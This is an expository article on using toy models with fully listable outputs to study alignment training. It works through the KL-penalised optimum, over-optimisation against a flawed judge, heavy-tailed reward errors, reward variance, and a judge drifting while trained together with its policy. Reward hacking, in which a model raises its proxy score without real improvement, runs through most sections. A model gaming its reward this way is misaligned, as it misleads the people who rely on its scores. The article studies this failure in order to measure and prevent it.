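# Toy models with fully listable outputs as testbeds for alignment training, and what they show about language models

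## What can be computed exactly when every output can be listed

In alignment training, developers take a language model that already writes fluent text and change which text it tends to write, usually towards answers that people find helpful and harmless. Most research on alignment training uses full language models, but a smaller line of work uses toy models with so few possible outputs that a computer can go through them all. Researchers can then calculate exact averages by summing over every output, whereas a full-scale experiment has to estimate them from samples. Toy models are less realistic, however, so a result can be accurate about the toy and still fail to transfer, that is, to hold in a full language model.

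### The training loop

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides into three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pre-trained model on examples of good answers. Next they sample pairs of answers from that model, ask people which they prefer, and fit a reward model (a second network that outputs a single number) to those choices. The last phase is a loop in which the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training rule shifts probability towards the answers that scored well. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that developers can also return to the second phase and refine the reward model using the updated language model and additional human feedback.

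The *policy* is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution π(y) over the outputs y it could give to a prompt. The *output space* is the set of all those outputs, and the *reference policy* π_ref is the policy before training. Training pushes up the *proxy reward* r(y), a score that stands in for what people want. The *judge* supplies this score. It can be a reward model, another language model or a table of numbers, and it may stay fixed or train alongside the policy.

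The *true quality* q*(y) measures how well an output y matches what people actually want, and for a real language model nobody can look it up. Rafailov and colleagues assume that human preferences come from some latent reward, "which we do not have access to". In a toy model, the experimenter defines q* in advance, hides it from the judge and uses it for measurement.

The training rule is usually some form of *policy gradient*, which raises the probability of outputs that score above the policy's current average and lowers the rest. The simplest case is a *tabular policy*, which has one adjustable number θ(y) per output and turns those numbers into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The slope of the average reward with respect to θ(y) is then π(y)·(r(y) − R), where π(y) is the output's probability, r(y) is its reward, and R is the average reward. Because of the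 factor π(y), the probability of an output that the policy almost never gives barely changes, even if its reward is high. Outputs of a real language model share parameters, so raising the probability of one answer changes the probabilities of many others as well.

### Five measurements that become finite sums

An *enumerable output space* is small enough for a computer to list every output and sum over them all. The computer can then calculate five quantities exactly. Each sum below runs over all N outputs.

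| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Expected true quality | Q(π) = Σ π(y)·q*(y) |
| Expected proxy reward | R(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y) |
| Entropy | H(π) = −Σ π(y)·log π(y) |
| KL divergence from the reference policy | KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) |
| Rank correlation of judge and true quality (no ties) | ρ = 1 − 6·Σ d(y)² / (N³ − N), where d(y) is the gap between y's rank under r and its rank under q* |

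Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. It is zero when the policy always gives the same output and log N when all N outputs are equally likely. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. Spearman's rank correlation runs from 1, when the judge puts all outputs in the right order, to −1, when it puts them in exactly the reverse order.

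These quantities make some loosely used terms precise enough to check. *Reward hacking* is a rise in R without a rise in Q. *Over-optimisation* is training past the point where further increases in R lower Q. *Judge drift* is a fall in the agreement between the judge and true quality, measured by ρ, as training updates the judge.

The rank correlation can mislead because it gives every output equal weight, including outputs that the policy never produces. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines a proxy's quality by its correlation with the true reward on samples from a base policy. The two figures can differ substantially, and a researcher with a full list of outputs can compute both.

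Reward hacking is possible even when ρ = 1. Suppose three outputs have true quality 0, 1 and 2, and the judge scores them 0, 1 and 10. The judge ranks them correctly, so ρ = 1. A policy that always gives the middle output has Q = 1 and R = 1. A policy that gives the top output 40% of the time and the bottom output otherwise has Q = 0.8 and R = 4. Moving from the first policy to the second raises R and lowers Q, which is reward hacking by the definition above.

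Reinforcement-learning theorists have long studied finite decision problems of this kind. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in general that, over the set of all randomised policies, a proxy and a true reward always rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless the two rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. The theorem shows that such a pair exists but, as Skalse and colleagues stress, does not guarantee that training will lead to those policies.

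When the outputs can't be listed, even the simplest of these sums has to be estimated. The KL divergence between two neural language models is a sum over infinitely many strings, so practitioners sample strings from the policy and average log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025, *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*). That average is unbiased but noisy, and it can be negative even though the true value never is. A popular correction keeps every estimate non-negative. Amini and colleagues tested it on a GPT-2 model they had tuned to write positive film reviews. With one sample per prompt, the correction gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54, while the other estimators agreed on 6.76. The correction is also unbiased in theory, and they traced the discrepancy to numerical instability.

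### The best policy under a KL penalty

Developers seldom maximise the proxy reward alone. They add a *KL penalty*, which charges the policy for moving away from the reference policy, and maximise

R(π) − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where β > 0 sets the price. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the text it learned from, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

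This problem has a known solution. *EXACT* (2026) derives it in a few lines with finite sums. Add a multiplier that forces the probabilities to total one, then set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero. What remains is that log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) equals r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for all outputs. Exponentiating gives π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β), or in full

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

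A developer can compute the numerator for any given answer, because it involves only that answer. The normalising constant Z depends on the judge's score for every possible answer, so listing them all makes it possible to compute Z exactly.

Researchers have developed several ways to avoid computing Z exactly. Rafailov and colleagues say that even estimating Z takes a lot of computation. Their method compares two answers to the same prompt, so log Z, which is the same for both, cancels. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) estimates Z by averaging exp(r(y)/β) over samples from the reference policy. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) replaces Z with an average reward plus a KL term.

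*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which Z, and therefore the optimal policy, can be computed exactly. It uses three symbols with reference probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and rewards for which exp(r) is 2/3, 1/9 and 2/9. At β = 1, multiplying each probability by its exp(r) gives 0.133, 0.033 and 0.111. These sum to Z = 0.278, and dividing by Z gives the optimal policy of 0.48, 0.12 and 0.40. Halving β weakens the penalty for departing from the reference probabilities and changes the optimal policy to 0.76, 0.03 and 0.21.

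A researcher who knows Z can also calculate how much further a policy can improve. Zhang restates the classical identity that, for any policy π, the penalised objective equals β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*). The maximum is therefore β·log Z, and a policy falls short of it by β times its KL divergence from the optimum. In the three-symbol case at β = 1, the maximum is −1.28 and the untrained policy scores −1.49, so its divergence from the optimum is 0.21. Without Z, a researcher watching the training loop cannot tell whether a run that has stopped improving has reached the maximum or got stuck below it. This maximum depends on the reward r, so if r is flawed, a policy that reaches it is optimal for the wrong objective.

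### How small is small enough

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 8 tokens and 4 positions to fill, there are 8⁴ = 4,096 possible outputs. Sarr (2026) trained a policy and its judge together in a space of this size in *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*. With 100,000 tokens and 500 positions, a few paragraphs of ordinary text, there are 100,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁵⁰⁰. Most of the increase comes from length. At 100,000 tokens, two positions give ten billion outputs and three give 10¹⁵. Any length-limited output space is finite, but listing every output is only practical if a computer can finish the list. Zhang assumes a finite vocabulary and bounded responses, and still calls the sum over them intractable.

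### Rare outputs

Suppose a policy gives some output with probability one in a million. The chance that it appears at least once in 10,000 samples is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000, or about 1%. An experimenter needs about three million samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A sum over the full list of outputs always includes it, weighted by its probability.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, show how much sampling brute force requires on small but real models. They fed random inputs to transformers with one, two and four layers, took each model's top next token from a vocabulary of 48,262, and estimated how often a given token came out, focusing on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. To get reference values, they ran 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) for each combination of model and input type, with eight input types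 in all. A token at the bottom of that probability range would still appear only about four times, so the "ground truth" there is fairly rough. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, add that plain sampling could not establish such reference values for realistic deployment.

Rare outputs can also dominate Z. Let the one-in-a-million output earn reward 1 and everything else 0, and set β = 0.05. Then exp(r/β) is about 485 million for the rare output, its term in Z is 485, and all other outputs together contribute 1. The optimal policy gives the rare output 99.8% of the time. Yet 99 out of 100 researchers who estimated Z from 10,000 reference samples would get exactly 1 and conclude that there was nothing to gain. (Whether training would ever find the output is another matter.)

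### Telling apart the reasons for a stalled run

Sarr built the 4,096-output model largely for diagnosis. When true quality stops rising, the policy may have stopped learning, the judge may have drifted, or the search may have collapsed onto a few outputs, and the exact measurements distinguish these causes. If the policy has stopped learning, R is as flat as Q, while entropy stays well above zero and ρ holds steady. If the judge has drifted, ρ falls, often while R is still climbing. If the search has collapsed, entropy is close to zero and the judge has almost nothing new to score. More than one of these can happen in the same run.

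When the judge changes during training, R can rise without any change in the policy. If every output can be listed, the researcher can score the old policy with the new judge over all outputs and compute how much of the rise came from the judge alone. A researcher working from samples would also have to check whether each small change in R is noise.

Exact measurement does not reduce variation between training runs, however. Training usually starts from random weights and learns from randomly drawn outputs, so two runs with different random seeds end in different places. One of Sarr's five baseline runs settled at a much worse solution than the others, and even when measured exactly, the five runs are still a small sample. This variation disappears only in a toy where the researcher also computes the gradient by summing over every output and starts training from fixed weights.

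### Three degrees of exactness

Researchers use "exact" for quite different kinds of calculation. Listing every whole output is the most demanding kind and the most general. Because the computer visits every output, the judge can follow any rule, however irregular, and the same loop can compute any quantity.

Some output spaces are too large to list but have enough structure for an exact sum. Yang and colleagues assume that the model draws each token independently and that the reward adds up token by token. Ten positions of their three symbols make 59,049 sequences, but the optimum's KL divergence from the reference is ten times the per-token value. At β = 1, the per-token value is 0.221, so the total is 2.21. Amini and colleagues mention deterministic finite-state automata, which move between a fixed number of states as they emit symbols and also have efficient exact algorithms.

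Another option is to group outputs. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) sorts responses into classes and collects the terms of Z by distinct reward value. With a pass-or-fail reward, Z has only two terms, (1 − p) + p·exp(1/β), where p is the reference policy's pass rate. The sum is then trivial to compute if p is known. Such structure also limits what a toy model can represent. For example, a model with independent tokens cannot learn that one word is good only after another.

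Any ordinary language model allows the weakest degree of exact computation. At each position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so sums over the next token are exact. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a complete answer also gives that answer's exact probability, but the sum over all complete answers can't be computed this way. Amini and colleagues compute the KL divergence exactly at each position and sample only the text that leads up to it. In their film-review test, this reduced the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.16 to 0.11 at one sample per prompt, and the estimate can no longer be negative. It is still an estimate because the beginnings of answers that enter the average are sampled at random.

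## A fixed, flawed reward over three possible answers

Over-optimisation can occur with only three possible outputs. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) works through a case with one prompt and three answers, called A, B and C here. The untrained policy gives A and B 49% of the time each and C the other 2%. The true quality of the answers, which Gans calls acceptability, is 0.9 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C.

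The proxy reward is a fixed formula, 0.6 × true quality + 0.4 × a spurious score. The spurious score represents a feature that raters happened to reward but that does not improve quality. The spurious scores for A, B and C are 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, and their proxy rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. C is the worst answer but gets the highest reward, by only 0.02.

A developer who tested this judge on samples from the untrained policy would probably be happy with it. The correlation between proxy reward and true quality on those samples is 0.88, because 98% of them are A or B and the judge puts A above B. But Spearman's rank correlation over all three answers is −0.5.

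### How true quality rises and then falls

Gans calculates that mean quality is 0.743 before training and tends to 0.4 as the KL penalty β goes to zero, because the optimal policy then always gives C. Mean quality at any positive β follows from the formula for the KL-penalised optimum.

| β | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Proxy reward R | True quality Q | KL from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
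| 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.190 | 0.038 | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.195 |
| 0.05 | 0.892 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.613 | 0.857 | 0.468 |
| 0.035 | 0.917 | 0.017 | 0.066 | 0.619 | 0.862 | 0.597 |
| 0.02 | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.622 | 0.850 | 0.701 |
| 0.01 | 0.768 | 0.000 | 0.232 | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.913 |
| 0.005 | 0.310 | 0.000 | 0.690 | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.302 |
| limit at 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.640 | 0.400 | 3.912 |

Quality peaks near β = 0.035. Below about β = 0.0083 the trained policy is worse than the untrained one.

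This happens because A's reward exceeds B's by 0.14, while C's exceeds A's by only 0.02. Training multiplies the odds of B against A by exp(−0.14/β) and the odds of C against A by exp(0.02/β). As the penalty weakens, A therefore displaces B long before C displaces A, and replacing B with A raises quality. C becomes as likely as A only when β falls to 0.0063.

Q peaks where the covariance of true quality and proxy reward under the current policy reaches zero, because that covariance equals the slope of Q with respect to 1/β. The covariance starts positive and turns negative when C becomes about four times as likely as B. Checking samples from the untrained policy measures only the starting covariance, so it can't show where the sign will change.

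Watching R doesn't help much either. Between the peak and the limit, R rises by only 0.021 while Q falls by 0.462, so on a chart of R the run would seem to have almost converged.

These results depend heavily on the chosen numbers. If C's spurious score were below 0.95, A would earn the highest reward, and quality would climb to 0.9 without falling. If the spurious scores were 0, 0 and 1, C would lead by 0.1, and quality would peak at only 0.819 near β = 0.09, then drop to 0.471 by β = 0.02. C's starting probability matters less. Making C ten thousand times rarer only lowers the β at which it becomes as likely as A from 0.0063 to 0.0016. For any finite list of answers with no ties in reward, the optimal policy almost always gives the highest-reward answer when the penalty is weak enough. Training therefore ends up doing harm whenever that answer is worse than the untrained average.

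### The optimum and the training run

The table lists optimal policies, which a real procedure may not get near. *Best-of-n* sampling, which draws n answers from the untrained policy and keeps the one with the highest reward, gets near them quickly. It returns C whenever C is among the n draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. Mean quality peaks at 0.844 with n = 4, drops below the untrained level at n = 19 and reaches 0.466 at n = 100.

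Gradient training of a tabular policy behaves very differently. Suppose the computer follows the exact gradient of R from the same start, with no penalty. The factor π(y) in the gradient makes C's number move slowly, while A's rises fast. C's probability therefore falls from 2% to about 0.2% before it recovers, and true quality climbs to about 0.90, higher than any policy in the table. The policy eventually collapses onto C, but this takes hundreds of times as long as the climb, so a researcher who stopped at any sensible point would conclude that the flawed reward was harmless.

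*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves a related result for a case where the initially less likely answer is the good one. Its untrained policy gives a second-best response twice the probability of the best response, and training again follows exact gradients on a tabular policy. Expected reward rises steadily while the probability of the best response first collapses, so the slow learning that delays a rare hack can also suppress a rare good answer. To finish within ε of the maximum reward, the run has to pass through a point where the probability of the best response is of order exp(−1/(4√ε)). For ε = 0.0001, the exponential is about 10⁻¹¹.

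### Errors with heavy tails

In the three-answer example, a strong enough penalty keeps the policy safe. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail to protect the policy when the judge's errors have a *heavy tail*. This means that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at), so enormous errors are rare but not negligibly so. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

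The construction takes all outputs with rewards above a high threshold t and raises their combined probability to c/t, for some constant c, scaling all other probabilities down slightly. If the average reward was initially zero, this raises it by about c or more, because each boosted output has a reward above t. The KL divergence from the original distribution is at most (c/t)·log(1/P), where P was the original probability of exceeding t. If the reward distribution has a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence approaches zero as t increases.

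Let P = t⁻³ and c = 10. With t = 1,000, the policy raises the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to 1%, with a KL divergence of 0.15. With t = 1,000,000, the KL divergence is 0.0003. Average reward rises by at least 10 in both cases. If instead P = e^(−t), which is not heavy-tailed, raising the probability in the same way gives a KL divergence of about 10 however large t gets.

As long as true quality is not itself heavy-tailed, it hardly changes, because the new policy differs from the old one on only a fraction c/t of outputs. The new policy can have arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and almost no improvement in true quality.

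Training won't necessarily find such policies, and Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence are more likely to grow together. They worry more about developers who cap the KL divergence or keep adjusting β to hit a fixed target. However, they also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's quality grows without limit as β goes to zero.

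A finite list of outputs can't have strictly heavy-tailed rewards, because its largest reward is finite. Kwa and colleagues point out that this also applies to language models with a limited context, so they use the term "effectively" heavy-tailed. The three-answer example can imitate the effect if C's reward is 100. Raising C's probability from 2% to 3% then gives a KL divergence of 0.002, adds about 1 to the average reward and lowers true quality by 0.0035. But a toy model with modest, bounded rewards will never show this failure, however long it trains.

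To see whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed rewards, Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B. The Pythia model's rewards on random tokens and Starling's rewards on Llama's texts both looked roughly normally distributed, which means light tails. It was unclear whether Starling's rewards on random tokens had light or heavy tails.

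Sampling is a poor way to find extremes, so the researchers also ran an adversarial search for high-scoring sequences. The best one scored 2.24 under Starling, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, but Llama's probability of generating it is around e^(−1340). A policy that used it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in average reward, and its KL divergence from Llama would be more than 13. This is decent evidence against catastrophic behaviour in these two models, but it isn't proof, because the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences and light-tailed rewards only suggest light-tailed errors.

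Light tails alone don't guarantee safety, because the theorem that gives this guarantee also requires errors to be independent of quality. In the three-answer example, the errors (proxy reward minus true quality) are −0.28 for A, −0.12 for B and +0.24 for C, so the proxy underrates A and B but overrates C, the worst answer. That dependence is enough to cause over-optimisation without any extreme values. Errors can do damage even if they average zero at every quality level. Kwa and colleagues describe a judge that scores very good and very bad outputs exactly but middling ones noisily. If the noise is spread more widely than quality, almost all the top scores go to middling outputs that were overrated by chance.

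### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A reward model can also rank every answer correctly and still train a policy poorly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces this to low *reward variance*, the variance of the reward over outputs drawn from the current policy. For a tabular policy, the squares of the gradient's components, π(y)·(r(y) − R), add up to at most the reward variance. If the variance is tiny, so is the gradient, and the objective is almost flat at the current policy.

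A new judge scores the same three answers, A, B and C, at 0.64, 0.63 and 0.48. It ranks all three pairs correctly, while the flawed judge ranks only one correctly. But at the first step of exact gradient training, true quality rises about 13 times as fast under the flawed judge. This is because the untrained policy puts nearly all its probability on A and B, which the flawed judge separates by 0.14 and the accurate judge by only 0.01. The reward variance under that policy is therefore 0.0050 for the flawed judge and 0.0005 for the accurate one, even though both judges' scores run from 0.48 to 0.64.

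The advantage is temporary. Given unlimited time, the accurate judge brings quality to 0.9 and the flawed one brings it to 0.4.

Reward variance also depends on the policy. If the untrained policy answered A 2% of the time and B and C 49% each, the accurate judge's reward variance would be 0.0057, and the policy would learn quickly from its rewards. A ranking of judges that ignores the policy can't account for this dependence.

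Razin and colleagues prove general versions of these points. For any ordinary language model that writes one token at a time, the time needed to raise expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises this lower bound tenfold. For tabular policies with N possible outputs, they show that training with a perfectly accurate judge can raise true quality arbitrarily slowly, while training with a judge that ranks at most 2/N of all pairs correctly can raise it quickly. With 4,096 outputs, 2/N is about 0.05%. In their proof, the judge that gives fast training assigns one good answer a much higher reward than everything else.

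Razin and colleagues ran their language-model experiments on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters and used ArmoRM, a strong reward model, as a stand-in for true quality. They trained five other reward models on different mixtures of data. On pairs of answers from the untrained policy, these five agreed with ArmoRM 59% to 66% of the time, and their reward variances ranged from 0.31 to 0.63. The researchers made a sixth reward model by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, which gave perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.11. They put all the reward models on a common scale before comparing variances, because multiplying the rewards by a constant would otherwise change the variance.

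Training with the sixth judge raised true quality much more slowly than training with the less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, or passes through the prompts, even training directly on ArmoRM's scores (variance 0.26) raised true quality less than training with one of the imperfect judges. After one epoch, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was highest, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of judges, so the exact values don't mean much, but their ordering matches the theory. With longer training under the imperfect judges, true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, as in the three-answer example.

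A further experiment paired four public reward models of up to 8 billion parameters with several Pythia and Llama 3.2 language models of up to 3 billion. The best reward model differed from one language model to another. The reward model with the highest variance always produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate, and true quality didn't rise accordingly.

### The same curve in language models

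Before Gans wrote down the three-answer case, researchers had already seen true quality rise and then fall under a fixed judge in language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using models of the GPT-3 generation. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

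The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the curves:

- gold gain = d·(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling
- gold gain = d·(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. Under the best-of-n formula, the gains peak at d = a/(2b) and are gone at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. For reinforcement learning, they are gone at about 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so the fall was gentler. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL as the smaller one.

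The same basic rise and fall appears with three answers and in full language models, and at least part of the explanation is the same. Gao and colleagues show that independent noise in the judge, whether normal or tightly bounded, would slow the gold score's rise but never reverse it. They attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy learned from, and C plays that role in the toy model. Their formulas have no counterpart with three answers, where Q levels off at 0.4 and the KL can't exceed 3.9.

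One of their findings doesn't hold in the toy model. They found that a KL penalty made no measurable difference to the gold score at a given KL, so it had the same effect as stopping early, although they warn that this may depend on training settings. With three answers, gradient training without a penalty reaches a quality of 0.88 at a KL of 0.5, while the KL-penalised optimum at the same KL has a quality of 0.86.

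Later work found the curve in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score. The formula's fitting error was half that of a quadratic curve. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between steps 15 and 45, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 0.500 to 0.333. By the end of the run, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen by 0.43.

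The KL divergence logged at step 45 of that run was 0.007. If that were the divergence over whole answers, a standard inequality between KL divergence and changes in probability would limit the difference in accuracy between the two checkpoints to about 0.08. The logged figure is therefore probably an average per token, though accuracy measured on 84 questions is also noisy. Comparisons of KL budgets between papers, or between a toy model and a language model, can easily go wrong if one figure is per token and the other is per answer.

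### How much reward a KL budget can buy

Gao and colleagues measured what particular training methods achieved. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive what the best possible method could achieve. For the KL-penalised optimum π*, the gain in the reward being optimised is exactly

β·[KL(π*‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π*)].

In the three-answer example at β = 0.1, the two divergences are 0.195 and 0.228. Their sum, 0.423, multiplied by β is 0.042, which matches the gain in R.

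*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues had earlier described the gold score as rising like the square root of the KL before it declines. Monteiro Paes and colleagues say their formula disproves square-root scaling for the optimum. The toy model suggests that square-root scaling still works as an approximation for small departures from the reference policy, where the optimal gain is about √(2 × reward variance × KL). This gives 0.044 at β = 0.1, close to the true gain of 0.042, but 0.151 at β = 0.005, where the true gain is 0.082. The approximation also shows that low reward variance, besides slowing training, limits how much reward can be gained within a small KL budget.

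Monteiro Paes and colleagues also rewrite the gain as a covariance under the untrained model, so a developer can estimate the whole frontier (the highest reward gain at each KL) before training. They did this for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model writing summaries and the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model answering harmful requests. Best-of-n followed the frontier closely at every KL. Two standard policy-gradient methods, PPO and GRPO, stayed far below it even after an extensive search over settings. This agrees with the three-answer example, where best-of-n moves towards the penalised optimum and gradient training follows a different path.

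The frontier is still an estimate, however, based on 10,000 samples per prompt. Best-of-n used at most 10,000 samples from the same model, so the agreement between best-of-n and the frontier is weak evidence about very rare high-reward answers.

The same covariance gives an exact expression for the quality lost by optimising a flawed reward instead of the true one. Because the expression contains the factor exp(error/β), Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that the loss grows as the penalty weakens. With three answers, the loss does eventually grow, but not steadily. It is 0.062 at β = 0.1, 0.043 at β = 0.05, 0.116 at β = 0.01 and 0.345 at β = 0.005. The loss dips because the flawed reward separates A from B less sharply than the true reward does, and weakening the penalty at first compensates for this, before the rising probability of C outweighs the gain.

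## A policy and its judge trained together on 4,096 sequences

In the three-answer example the judge never changes, so any harm comes from errors it had at the start. Many training schemes also update the judge. If the judge learns from the policy's outputs while the policy learns from the judge's scores, the judge may come to favour whatever the policy already does, and its scores can rise without the outputs improving. Sarr tested this in May 2026 on the space of 4,096 sequences. The study is a self-published post on Sarr's website, with a link to the code.

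An earlier post by Sarr, *The Path Forward*, describes two ways joint training might fail. In a collapse, the judge ends up giving high scores to everything the policy writes, which leaves the policy nothing to learn from. In bias amplification, a small bias in the judge grows with each round. For example, if the judge slightly favours long answers, the policy writes longer ones, and the judge then trains on those and favours length even more.

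### One training iteration

The policy and the judge are separate gated recurrent units (GRUs), small neural networks that read a sequence one token at a time and keep a running summary of it. At each of the four positions, the policy gives a probability for each of the eight tokens. There are 585 possible beginnings of zero to three tokens, so 585 next-token distributions determine the probabilities of all 4,096 sequences. The judge reads a whole sequence and outputs one score.

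Sarr fixes the true quality q* of every sequence in advance and pretrains the judge until its scores partly agree with q*. After that, q* is hidden from the judge. The baseline then repeats these steps:

1. The policy generates sequences.
2. The judge scores them.
3. A training rule changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring sequences more likely.
4. Another training rule updates the judge on the policy's sequences, without using q*.

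After each iteration, Sarr computes four of the exact measurements defined earlier: expected true quality Q, the judge's agreement with q* (ρ), entropy, and the judge's average score R. Training does not use these measurements.

Sarr's post gives neither the formulas for the two training rules nor the number of iterations per run. The missing formula matters most for the judge, which has no access to q* and so must get its training target from inside the loop, perhaps from its own earlier scores. Different targets could cause very different amounts of drift.

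The two networks share no weights, so updating the judge can't directly damage the policy. Language models sometimes use the same weights for both. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026), one small set of added weights served as both policy and judge in a code-writing model. The model passed more tests during training but did worse on HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark, and the average length of the sequences it trained on fell from 185 tokens to 86.

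### The baseline stalls after one iteration

Sarr ran the baseline with five random seeds. In most of them, true quality jumped in the first iteration and then barely moved. One seed settled at a much lower quality. The judge's agreement with q* fell, most steeply at the beginning, and finished at an average of 0.449. Entropy also collapsed, and by iteration 3 the policy was producing nearly the same sequence every time. The judge's average score for the policy's outputs still kept rising until the end of the run.

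Sarr attributes this to judge drift combined with entropy collapse. The policy improves early and its distribution narrows. The judge then trains on fewer and fewer distinct sequences, so its scores for all the others drift, and its rising scores for the policy's outputs no longer reflect improvement. Sarr notes that self-rewarding language models tend to stall after three or four rounds, and suggests that the same process finishes sooner in such a small space.

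By the definitions given earlier, this is reward hacking but not over-optimisation, because R rises while Q stays flat instead of falling. The entropy collapse probably helps prevent a fall in Q. Suppose the policy gives one sequence 99% of the time and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the others. Each of the others has a probability of about 2.4 in a million, too low for the policy gradient to change it much. The policy is therefore unlikely to move to other sequences, whether better or worse.

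As noted earlier, R can rise because of the judge alone. The change over one iteration splits exactly into two sums:

ΔR = Σ [π_new(y) − π_old(y)]·r_old(y) + Σ π_new(y)·[r_new(y) − r_old(y)]

The first sum is the part due to the policy, scored by the old judge, and the second is the part due to the judge. Once the policy gives nearly the same sequence every time, the first sum is close to zero unless the policy switches to a different sequence. Most of the later rise must therefore come from the judge giving higher scores to sequences the policy was already producing.

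That could be harmless. If the judge added 1 to every score, R would rise by 1, but ρ and the policy gradient would stay the same, because the gradient depends only on differences from the average. Sarr doesn't report the judge's average score over all 4,096 sequences. If that average rose as fast as R, the judge was merely inflating its scores, but if R rose faster, the judge was increasingly favouring the policy's own outputs.

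### Six changes to the judge

Sarr compared the baseline with six variations. Most of them appear in some form in *The Path Forward*, so Sarr did not choose those after seeing the baseline fail. The last column of the table places each result on a scale from the baseline (0%) to the variation in which the judge keeps learning from q* (100%).

| Condition | Mean final quality Q | Mean final agreement ρ | Share of the gap closed |
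|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.594 | 0.449 | 0% |
| Frozen judge | 1.610 | 0.718 | 3% |
| Judge ensemble | 1.747 | 0.480 | 25% |
| Periodic reset | 1.770 | 0.718 | 28% |
| Slower judge updates | 1.912 | 0.674 | 51% |
| Slower updates with correction | 1.977 | 0.715 | 62% |
| Judge anchored to true quality | 2.214 | 0.993 | 100% |

In the frozen-judge run, the judge stays as it was after pretraining, so the policy trains against a fixed, flawed reward. The frozen judge's agreement of 0.718 is also a good estimate of the judge's starting agreement in the other runs. If that estimate is right, the baseline judge's rank correlation fell by about 0.27.

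A **judge ensemble** trains the policy on the average score of three or five judges that start from different random weights. Averaging cancels errors that the judges don't share. But all the judges train on the same policy's outputs, so they can drift in the same direction. The ensemble's final agreement is only 0.031 above the baseline's.

Sarr resets the judge towards its pretrained state every three or five iterations. The final agreement matches the frozen judge's to three decimals, as expected if it was measured straight after a reset, so it is weak evidence of how far the judge drifted between resets. Resetting the judge also doesn't restore the policy's entropy, which is already near zero by the first reset if it collapses as fast as in the baseline.

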